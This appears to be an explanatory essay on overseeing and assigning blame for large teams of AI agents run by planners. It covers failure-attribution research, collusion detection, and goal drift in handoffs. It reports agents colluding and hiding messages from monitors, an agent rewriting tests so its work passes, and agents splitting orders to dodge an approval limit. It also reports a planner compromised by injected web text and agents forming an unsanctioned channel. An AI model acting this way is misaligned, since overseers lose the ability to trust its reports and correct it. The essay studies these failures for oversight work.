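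People can instead review only exceptions, such as a worker that goes silent for 30 minutes, exceeds its budget or tries to open a forbidden file. This takes little work and catches many stuck agents, but somebody has to think of the right rule in advance. The agent that deleted the experiment kept working and passed its test, so none of these three rules would have caught it.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

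To fix a failed run, the planner needs to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task called *failure attribution*. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, and in each one experts marked the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed. In 126 of the logs, a program assembled the team automatically, and these logs average nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team with a central planner and fixed roles, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

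*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts at the step where a failure becomes visible and traces back to the earlier results that fed into it. A model then marks where each error entered, spread or was corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps. For each one, the model judges whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

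Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models to find the step directly. The table shows the percentage of logs in which each method found the right agent and the right step:

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
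| A model given the whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

A newer model with a simple prompt does about as well as an elaborate method built around an older model. But the percentages in Zheng and colleagues' study appear to come from test sets of only 28 and 63 logs, so a single log in the smaller set, Magentic-One, would change a score by almost four points.

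The best methods find the step that caused the failure in only about a third of the Magentic-One logs and half of the others. They find the agent responsible three times out of four, which is accurate enough to decide which agent's log to read first but not to cut an agent's budget automatically. Finding the agent responsible among 1,000 is likely to be much harder than in these small teams.

The logs in Who&When contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. They collected 220 failed runs with the inputs and system settings included. An agent that searched the full records identified the component responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time and the step responsible 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, it identified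 the step only about 17% of the time. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. These figures assume that the correct answer to the task is known. Without it, step accuracy from the records alone fell to 26.1%, and a planner often won't know the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. Suppose the worker on prices invents a figure and the checker fails to catch it. The worker is at fault under the Who&When definition, but Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault, each with its own steps and types of failure. This seems closer to how large projects fail, and the planner in this example should probably fix both agents.

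People don't always agree on which step is wrong either. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairs of people agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept only the runs for which at least two of three people chose the same step, so its benchmark leaves out the most ambiguous failures. Some of the apparent errors in these studies may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

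A program can also score well at locating first errors without reading anything. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1% of first errors were in the first step, so always guessing that step scores 68.1%.

Specialised tools may do better than large general models. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on 1,423 long runs by single agents, and the best model found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a small model they trained for this task, did better than all six. When Scout chose the best of an agent's several attempts, success on a set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

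The internal activity of the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested also contained more information than their answers did. When asked directly, Qwen 7B found the faulty step in at most 14% of the shorter logs, while a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found it in 48%. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, which probably explains part of the gap. Speed also matters when there are thousands of logs. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lightweight tool that generates no text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model.

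### Using the planner's messages as a record

If a planner gives every instruction and receives every result, its messages form a short history of the run. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this history to compare repeated runs of the same task. The tool ignores the workers' logs and marks a new stage wherever a planner message differs sharply in meaning from the one before. A language model then describes each stage as a milestone, such as finding an exchange rate. After a developer corrects the list, the tool shows which runs reached which milestones.

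In a case study, a developer examined five runs that failed at different milestones in rebalancing an investment portfolio. In some runs, agents kept searching the same kinds of websites without producing an error message. Others got further because the planner told the agents to write a program to fetch the data instead.

The evidence is limited to this case study and interviews, and developers still wanted access to the raw logs. They were right to want it, because the planner's messages contain only the information the planner has. If a worker deletes a directory and doesn't report it, the deletion won't appear in those messages. A tree with 1,111 planners also has 1,111 sets of messages, although reading the top 11 might be enough to see where a project changed direction.

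### Faults that don't show up in one log

Suppose 500 workers each request one page a second from a supplier's website. Every worker stays within its limit, but together they may bring the site down. To detect this, the monitor would have to count requests to each site across all agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a list of research the foundation wants to fund, describes collusion and cascading failures as problems of this kind. The list includes tools that trace a failure through chains of delegation, and circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or stop activity when a measurement passes a limit.

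In a cascade, an error spreads from agent to agent. Suppose each agent that uses a wrong figure passes it on to R others, on average, before somebody corrects it. If R is 0.8, the error reaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. At 0.95 it reaches 20, and above 1 it can spread through most of the population. A monitor can estimate R by recording where each figure came from and counting how many agents reuse it. These records would also expose false agreement, such as when forty agents cite the same market size, each with a proper reference to another agent, but every reference leads back to one worker's guess.

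Collusion means agents secretly coordinate against the principal's interests. For example, two coding agents might approve each other's faulty changes. Each approval would look normal on its own, so the monitor has to compare approval rates across pairs of agents. If reviewers normally reject 20% of changes, an honest reviewer has about a 0.12% chance of approving 30 of another agent's changes in a row. But among 1,000 honest pairs with 30 reviews each, about one would show this pattern by chance, so it justifies rechecking the 30 changes but doesn't prove collusion.

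Agents may also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) found that even strong Claude models couldn't detect such messages from the transcripts unless they had seen examples of the code. Probes of the agents' internal activity did much better. For every model tested, the best method gave a colluding case a higher score than an honest one at least 99% of the time. However, the researchers had instructed these agents to collude, and the probes worked less well on uninstructed collusion. The 99% figure also doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise in a population where collusion is very rare.

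*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets up a harder test. A group of agents discusses a decision over four rounds while a hidden subset may be colluding, and the monitor has to name the colluders. Some groups are honest but resemble colluding ones, because their agents coordinate honestly in a private channel or refuse instructions to collude. A planner's workers coordinate privately all the time, so a monitor that can't tell these honest groups from colluding ones would be of little use to the planner.

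### When a measure becomes the target

Suppose a planner judges its price workers by the number of shops they finish per hour. A worker has 20 shops that publish their prices and take three minutes each, and 20 that hide them and take 15. If it visits them in random order, it finishes about seven in the first hour. If it does the easy ones first, it finishes 20. Its score triples, although it is no faster and the company has learned nothing about hidden prices. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

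An agent can work toward raising a measure because its training rewarded a high number or because its instructions define success that way. Selection can also favor high numbers, even if no agent is trying to raise them. If the planner gives more workers to the branches with the highest counts and copies those branches' instructions elsewhere, whatever produced the counts will spread. For example, a sub-planner that happens to write very small tasks will complete more of them and seem to get more done, so the planner may put it in charge of more work.

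An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) describes how Google tries to prevent this when its agent teams move large programs to new code. The agents work on a module only after everything it depends on compiles, and the system checks the module against the original tests. The agents therefore shouldn't be able to replace a missing part with a placeholder or rewrite the tests. They could still write code that handles only the tested cases, so the planner also needs tests that the agents never see.

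Another safeguard is to keep some measures out of rewards and budgets. OpenAI uses falling user sentiment only to decide which conversations to inspect, and doesn't train its models to improve sentiment. A model trained to improve it could learn to keep users happy while breaking the rules, and sentiment would no longer help find the violations.

The number of alarms can become a target in the same way. If a sub-planner loses budget whenever its branch reports a problem, it has a reason to stop reporting problems. The planner could instead penalise a sub-planner only for problems that it fails to report and an outside check later finds.

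## How central coordination fails

A planner can give 1,000 agents a goal by writing one instruction, so a single mistake in it can misdirect all of them. Suppose the bicycle company's planner asks 1,000 workers for competitors' prices on 03/04. If the workers were people, they would probably disagree about whether that means 3 April or 4 March, and somebody would notice. If they are copies of one model, they will probably all pick the same date, and if it is the wrong one, the table of prices will have no inconsistencies to reveal the mistake.

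### A wrong goal reaches everyone

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given run. If the faults are independent, ten agents fail on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If all the agents share one fault that appears in 1% of runs, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 100, because either every agent fails or none do. A company whose agents share this fault will usually see dozens of perfect runs before one in which they all fail.

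Most real populations are somewhere in between. If n agents each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance in the number of failures is

n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, from 3.1 to 10.4.

Copies of one model tend to fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. An attacker can exploit it. In the report's hypothetical example, fraudsters find a phrasing that a bank's model misclassifies, and all five agents adapted from that model approve the fraudulent transactions.

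Using different models only partly prevents agents from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so mixing models may become less useful as models improve.

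In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), pairs of agents from the same model family agreed 87.9% of the time on a hard test, and pairs from different families 83.4%. If we treat agreement as correlation, as the paper does, 30 agents from one family are equivalent to about 1.13 independent agents, and 30 from three families to about 1.18.

Results from programming are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Ron and colleagues, who had three AI-written versions of a program vote on each output and cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as if the models' errors were independent. The results depended heavily on the choice of models, so a planner should test which models make different mistakes on tasks with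 known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group is.

Having more models check the work doesn't help if the goal itself is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a group of models of any size still judges the work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If the planner asks for purchase prices when the company needs lease prices, five different models will all confirm that the purchase prices are correct.

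A safeguard that uses fewer resources is to release a new goal in stages. The planner gives it to ten workers first, and somebody compares their results with what the company originally asked for. If the goal is wrong, ten workers have wasted their time instead of 1,000. This delays the other 990 workers, and it won't catch faults that appear only at full scale, such as too many workers using one website.

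### When the planner is wrong or compromised

Zhu and colleagues attributed most failures in their small systems to the planner. Workers under a central planner generally can't see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues note, so they are often badly placed to notice the planner's failures.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered questions about recent facts less accurately when a planner had to delegate the web search. It tested four models on simple facts, such as the year a book came out. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, a planner without web access had to pass each question to a worker, a fresh copy of the same model with a search tool. On facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements got 77% right on average. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% and the planner with workers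 got 66%. The worst case was GPT-5 on economic growth rates for 2025, where accuracy fell from 89% with the single agent to 35% with the planner and workers.

Planners caused some of the errors by adding details to the questions. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about new books and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right only 6% of the time. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told its worker to find the release year of a song with that title. The worker correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. It never received the original request, so it could not detect that the question was about a book.

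Planners also missed problems that their workers ran into. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when a planner had to delegate. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, while a planner sees only its worker's final answer. Telling workers to report such errors helped only a little. One of the models, Qwen, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight tests. The models are from 2025, but newer planners also have a training cutoff and could make the same kind of mistake about newer books.

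A compromised planner is more dangerous than a mistaken one. If an attacker gets a planner to accept a false objective, for example through text on a web page it reads, the workers still receive orders in the usual format from the usual sender, and each order may look harmless on its own. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, therefore want to limit what a planner can see and do. For example, a planner that assigns research tasks does not need customers' bank details. The paper also warns against letting any one agent read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to the outside world, because an attacker could use that combination to steal the data.

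The company can also keep a backup planner, which takes over if the first stops responding. The backup needs an up-to-date copy of the plan, like the one Google's Orchestrator wrote for its successors. The company also needs a way to keep both planners from giving orders at once, since the first may only have lost its connection for a minute. Version numbers can help here too, if each new planner gets a higher number and workers ignore orders from earlier planners.

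A backup planner can take over after a crash, but if the first planner misunderstood the objective, a backup running the same model on the same notes will probably continue the mistake. Hyland and colleagues suggest using several independent planners that check each other, with people making the decisions that matter most for safety. These planners are useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. Having them vote works better for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete a database, than for whole plans, because three good planners may divide the same project in three different ways.

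### Letting workers question a goal

Workers can catch some of the planner's mistakes if they have the original request and permission to question their instructions. *AION* (2026) describes a system for analysing data over time in which workers may ask whether the planner posed the wrong question. Reviewers' objections override routine decisions to carry on, so the agents doing the work can't simply dismiss them.

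A worker should also be able to return a task that it can't do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that a capable planner may wrongly assume that a worker has an ability it lacks. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) goes further and considers letting a machine refuse a command because it has something more important to do, or because it believes another agent is more responsible for the task. This seems risky in a large population, because nobody does the task if 1,000 copies all decide that another agent is more responsible.

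Letting a worker raise an objection and pause is safer than letting it choose a different goal. Objections should go to a person or a separate monitor as well as to the planner, because a compromised planner could ignore them. If the workers are copies of one model, hundreds of them may send the same objection. Whoever reviews it needs to read it only once and shouldn't count it as hundreds of independent opinions.

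Agents that are allowed to ask questions may not do so unless they are told to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. It found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo calculations. If workers trust their own planner as much, permission to ask questions won't be enough, and their instructions should require them to compare the goal with the original request before starting.

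### Goals that change on the way down

In a tree of planners, each sub-planner rewrites its goal for the agents below. Suppose the bicycle company lets its planner spend $20,000 on sample bicycles once the finance manager approves the order. The planner tells a sub-planner that the budget is $20,000 and that approval is on its way. The sub-planner tells a worker to order the bicycles. The worker now has no reason to wait for approval, even though neither planner said anything obviously false.

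Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss. In each of 1,296 trials, a reviewing model had already noticed a condition that ruled out some action, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff note for another agent, which couldn't see the full policy. When the note repeated the condition in full, the second agent never took the forbidden action. The results were much worse for other kinds of note:

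| Handoff note | Condition lost or weakened | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the condition in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Leaves the condition for somebody else to handle | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The condition often stayed in the text but was no longer presented as binding. In one note, the missing approval was called a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

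Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged notes by adding four facts: that the action must wait, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of agents that took the forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling agents to check for authorisation, without repairing the notes, reduced the share to 1.6%. This instruction protects the immediate step, but the next agent to read the note may not receive it.

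These tasks were artificial, and the researchers chose handoffs they expected to weaken the conditions, so we shouldn't expect an ordinary project to lose 97% of its conditions. The fix is still easy to adopt. A planner can write hard limits in a separate block that sub-planners must pass on word for word, and let them rewrite the rest.

Software can also enforce some limits regardless of what the notes contain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received. The spending limits an agent passes on must also total no more than its own. If a planner with $20,000 lets ten sub-planners spend $20,000 each, none of them has more authority than the planner, but together they can spend $200,000.

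*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that goals can also drift because an agent whose success depends on approval will work towards what it expects the level above to approve. In a chain, agents at each level guess imperfectly, and the errors build up unnoticed. The paper proposes keeping a record of reasons that agents at any level can examine. For example, if the record states that the finance manager has to approve an order because the company is short of cash, a worker three levels down can see why the order must wait.

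### How common these failures are

Researchers have sorted such failures into several overlapping lists. The best-known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three groups:

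- **System design:** for example, an agent violates its task description or has no clear rule for when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent ignores another's input or drifts away from its task.
- **Verification:** agents check results badly or not at all.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't prevent all of these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Newer work partly supports this. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents that investigate problems. It reports rates of 11.8% for disobeying the task description, 9.1% for wrongly approving a bad result, 7.4% for drifting from the task and 6.8% for failing to ask about something unclear. Withholding information, whether deliberately or accidentally, was rare, at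 0.8%. But one of the three models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, consistently had fewer failures than the other two, so a better model helps.

The Gradient Institute's list of six failure modes concentrates on how agents affect each other. Besides monoculture, it includes errors that cascade from agent to agent, failures of communication, conformity, poor understanding of what other agents know, and conflicts between agents' goals. Its examples are invented but plausible. In one, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A second agent takes this to mean fixed and tells the public to use power normally, which causes another blackout. In another, a retailer tells one agent to keep products in stock and a second to keep spending down. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into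 purchases of $9,999. A planner that assigns conflicting goals can cause this even if every agent understands its instructions.

Shekkizhar and colleagues list 20 failure modes for agents with different principals. In one, agents drop or change limits such as price ceilings when they delegate. In another, the lead agent files its final report before the other agents have replied, which happened more often in larger teams.

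### When agents defer to each other

Conformity can make a changed goal harder to detect, because agents that might have disagreed no longer do. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and opinions and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents went through ten rounds seeing only their own earlier text, and even then they lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average. The groups ended with less variety than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 of the group runs every agent that held a view ended up on the same side.

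Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways to preserve disagreement, including hiding names and showing the arguments in different orders. These mostly delayed the loss of disagreement by about one round. The models were small and the topics had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show how often stronger agents would persuade each other of something false.

Mixing models has had uneven results here too. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debating teams that combined two small models did worse than a team of only the better model in six of eight comparisons. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixing models restored variety in groups where some members had more authority, though it tested these groups on only five topics. A planner can avoid much of the problem by collecting each checker's answer before the checkers read each other's.

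### Goals from outside the hierarchy

An agent can also pick up a goal that no planner gave it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an incident that also affected the AI company Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated formed an unsanctioned channel. Some of them began assigning work to others.

Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both instructions and information as text. A price worker should use another worker's report that a website is down, but it should refuse if that worker writes that everyone should now collect customer names, even if the second message is just as polite.

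*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) argues that a group of agents can develop its own goals without an attacker. Working together requires effort outside any agent's task, such as keeping shared notes in order and settling who does what. Agents that do this work may come to treat keeping the group going as a goal in itself. Sunehag recommends training agents to leave authority over such arrangements with their users, including when other agents try to redirect them. The argument is mostly theoretical and doesn't establish how often such goals would arise in a well-run system.

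OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Software can support this by attaching a digital signature to every goal from the planner. Workers would then treat unsigned messages as information that may change how they do their task but can't give them a new task. Signatures don't help if the planner adopts a goal from an outside message and signs it, so each goal should also cite the principal's instruction that authorised it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that this kind of link often disappears between agents, which makes it impossible to trace an action back to the person who approved it.

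### Are decentralised systems safer?

Hyland and colleagues argue that systems of many limited agents are inherently safer than one powerful model, which is a central point of failure. This is more a reason to limit each agent than to remove planners, since their proposal allows planners with narrow powers. But it raises the question of whether the bicycle company should replace its planner with several independent ones.

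Suppose one planner directs 1,000 agents and has a 1% chance of setting a wrong goal. If ten planners direct 100 agents each instead, and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the average number of misdirected agents is still ten. The chance that all 1,000 go wrong falls from 1% to almost zero, but the chance that at least one group goes wrong rises from 1% to 9.6%. If the damage grows with the number of misdirected agents, as when they waste money by acting on the wrong prices, many small failures are easier to survive than one huge one. If a single group can do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the risk of that harm is almost ten times as high with ten planners as with one.

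Decentralised agents also fail in their own ways. The Gradient Institute, relying on judgement rather than measurement, rates systems without a central planner as more exposed to conformity and to misunderstandings about what other agents know, and no less exposed to monoculture. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) adds that teams of agents can end up with conflicting versions of shared information, and that language models tend to agree when they should object.

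The larger loss from giving up central planning is the ability to correct a wrong goal in one place. A central planner that discovers a wrong goal can send a new one to every agent. Ten independent planners may each have to discover the mistake, and one may disagree that it is a mistake. If agents choose their own goals, there may be nobody with the authority to change those goals.

A system can divide planning among several planners and still have a single control that stops all the work. OpenAI's Control Room can halt research jobs across the company, but setting their goals is a separate function. The bicycle company could likewise have several planners and one simple stop control that none of them can change. That control is also a single point of failure, but if it halts everything by mistake, the company usually just loses some time, which is better than having 1,000 agents continue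 with the wrong goal. The exception is work that is dangerous to interrupt, such as the shop's switch to a new database.

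## Who is responsible for what the agents do

Stopping the agents limits the damage, but somebody still has to answer for the harm already done. Suppose the bicycle company's purchasing manager tells its planner, which runs on another firm's model, to cut the cost of parts by 5%. The planner asks a frame supplier's sales agent for 5% off an $80,000 order and says the company may otherwise buy elsewhere. The sales agent agrees and tells the supplier's booking agent to save $4,000 on outside services. The booking agent cancels a $4,000 inspection of the welds. Months later, a weld cracks and a courier riding one of the bicycles breaks a leg.

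| | Part in the cancellation | Reason to look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Set the goal | Never mentioned inspections |
| Planner | Passed the goal to the supplier, with a threat to leave | Couldn't see the supplier's bookings |
| Sales agent | Interpreted the goal as a cut in outside services | Left the choice of service to the booking agent |
| Booking agent | Carried out the goal by cancelling the inspection | Had permission to cancel any booking |

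Besides these four, a developer trained the planner's model, and the supplier's operations manager gave the booking agent its permissions. Failure attribution might identify the cancellation as the decisive step, which would help the supplier repair its system but wouldn't settle who should pay the courier.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He wanted to judge each person by what that person contributed, and to excuse people who couldn't have known better or had no choice. He rejected blaming only whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

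By that standard, the operations manager seems most to blame. Anyone who runs a frame factory knows what a weld inspection is for, and the manager could have excluded inspections from the booking agent's permissions in a minute. The purchasing manager is less to blame, though a careful one might have told the planner not to seek savings on safety. But no person made the two decisions that led from a price cut to a missing inspection.

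The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning while in use create a responsibility gap. We hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they control it, and control requires some ability to predict what it will do. If a machine keeps learning, perhaps nobody can predict its behaviour, and then it seems unfair to blame anyone. Most language models don't learn while in use, but nobody can list in advance every way a model might interpret an order to save $4,000.

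A common view is that a company that deploys a population of agents should be responsible for what they do, because it knew it couldn't predict all their actions, used them anyway and benefited from their work. Many places apply a similar rule to dog owners, who must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. The argument is convincing for compensation but less so for blame, since a company can owe money even if nobody in it did anything wrong.

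In a chain of agents, the reply also applies to more than one company. The bicycle company deployed the planner, and the supplier deployed the other two agents. How they expect to share the cost of an injury affects the precautions they take. Suppose skipping the inspection creates a 5% chance of an injury that costs $300,000, for an expected cost of $15,000. A supplier that expects to pay the full cost will keep the $4,000 inspection, but one that expects to pay only a fifth will cancel it, because its share of the expected cost is $3,000.

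The model's developer may also share responsibility. If the model tends to set savings targets without safety limits, every company that builds a planner on it has the same problem, and the developer is in the best position to fix it for all of them.

### Whether a planner makes blame easier to place

Inside the bicycle company, the planner makes the goal easy to trace, because the log contains one instruction from one manager and one message to the supplier. If 1,000 agents had each looked for savings on their own, an investigator would have to work out where the pressure on the supplier came from. The log also shows that neither the instruction nor the message limits how the supplier may save money.

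The record of what the agents did stops at the company's boundary. The last entry in the planner's log is a lower price, and the supplier has little reason to share its own log. There is also little guidance for this situation. Reid and colleagues, for example, covered only agents that a single organisation controls and left separately governed agents to future work.

A planner can also hide responsibility by reducing the number of people who know what is going on. Without agents, someone at the supplier would have had to phone the inspector, and might have objected. Here the purchasing manager can ask for 5%, get it, and never learn how the supplier did it. A manager who would rather not know could use a planner to avoid finding out.

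Recording a single source for each goal shows who set it, but not whether that person is to blame. A sensible rule would be that people who set a goal are responsible for leaving out limits that a careful manager would have included, and people who grant a permission are responsible for its foreseeable uses. Under this rule, someone can be responsible when an agent cancels an inspection, even if nobody told it to.

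The supplier could instead make an employee approve every change to its bookings. With 600 changes in an eight-hour day, the employee would have 48 seconds for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who have no meaningful control over a system but are there to take the blame when it fails. The employee would have approved the cancellation, but the mistake was designing the job that way.

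### Permissions that shrink at each handover

As with spending limits, a planner shouldn't pass on more authority than it has, and a worker should get only the permissions its task needs. Suppose the bicycle company's planner may read sales figures, ask for quotes and place orders. A worker that collects frame prices should get only the permission to ask for quotes.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* calls this privilege attenuation and adds several refinements. A permission can cover a single operation, such as moving a booking but not cancelling it. An agent should get access to high-stakes systems only for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. It may also need a separate permission to pass its permissions on, because an agent that can do a job isn't necessarily good at judging who else can. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should immediately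 revoke its access along the whole chain.

But shrinking permissions wouldn't have stopped the booking agent from cancelling the inspection. The planner had no power to cancel anything at the supplier's factory, so it had none to pass on. The booking agent got that power from its own employer and used it to carry out a request that came originally from someone else.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after an example that Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. An attacker can exploit an AI agent in the same way, but the problem can also happen without anyone intending harm, as in the inspection case.

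Before acting on a request, the booking agent should check the sender's permissions as well as its own. If the sales agent is allowed to offer discounts but not to cancel inspections, the booking agent should leave any request from it to cancel one for a person to decide. This works only if the system marks inspections as needing special permission, because an entry that reads "outside contractor, three hours" gives the booking agent no reason to stop.

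### Agent identifiers and signed records

To check a request in this way, the booking agent has to know who sent it and on whose authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving people and agents decentralised identifiers, which holders can prove are theirs with a cryptographic key instead of relying on a central registry. An agent's owner signs a credential that states what the agent may do and when the credential expires, and can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. The proposal separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which only gives the agent a temporary right to act.

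Such a credential would show that the operations manager had let the booking agent cancel any booking, which is useful evidence about who made the mistake. It would be less useful if one manager had signed credentials for 1,000 agents without reading them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* adds a signed record of each finished task, in which one agent certifies that another completed it on a given date and to a given specification. In a chain, each agent checks the one below it and sends a signed report upwards. The planner would never inspect the booking agent's work and would have to rely on the sales agent's ability to check it. The supplier may also want to hide from its customers which outside services and software it uses.

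In this case, the sales agent could truthfully sign off the cancelled inspection as a success, because the specification was to save $4,000 and the booking agent did. The signature makes it hard to deny later who approved the work, but it doesn't correct a specification that left out safety.

The paper proposes that liability follow the contracts between the parties. If the bicycle company loses money on the frames, it claims from the supplier, which can then claim from whoever provided the booking agent, and neither can avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. Agents would also put down a deposit before starting work, and could lose it if the other side successfully disputed the result. These rules may work well for late or shoddy work between companies, but a deposit in proportion to a $4,000 job would cover very little of a $300,000 injury. The courier, whose employer bought the bicycle,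 has no contract with anyone in the chain and so has no contractual claim against them.

For long chains, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice the company behind it would have to accept the liability. With a firebreak at the sales agent, the supplier would have faced the whole expected cost of $15,000 and had good reason to keep the inspection.

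Agents that compete on price have an incentive to skip expensive safety checks, so the paper also proposes rules that make some checks impossible to bypass. For example, the supplier's shipping system could block any frame that lacks an inspection certificate. Cancelling the inspection visit would then delay the order, and somebody would probably ask why.

### What developers tell their models to do

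Model developers publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow, and some of these rules cover instructions from other AIs. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system-level instructions, then instructions from the developer who builds on the model, and then the user's. Output from tools, which can include text from another program or agent, has no authority unless someone higher in this order has delegated some to it.

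The booking agent's behaviour could therefore depend on how the supplier's software delivers the sales agent's message. The model should normally obey the message if it arrives as a user's request, but should treat it as information if it arrives as the output of a tool. The engineers who connect the agents make this choice, perhaps without realising that they are deciding whether the booking agent takes instructions from the sales agent.

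Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a copy of Claude that directs other copies counts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. The directing copy should treat the results they send back as information, not as orders. Claude should be courteous to an agent that works for somebody else but doesn't have to do what it asks, because that agent isn't one of its principals.

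If every agent in the case ran on Claude, the sales agent should treat the planner's demand as an offer from a customer, but the booking agent should treat the sales agent roughly as an employee treats a manager. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the booking agent should give it. Claude's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who "won't violate safety codes that protect others". That suggests the booking agent should refuse to cancel a required weld inspection, or at least ask first. But an order to save $4,000 looks harmless, so the booking agent would have to recognise the danger in its own choice of what to cut.

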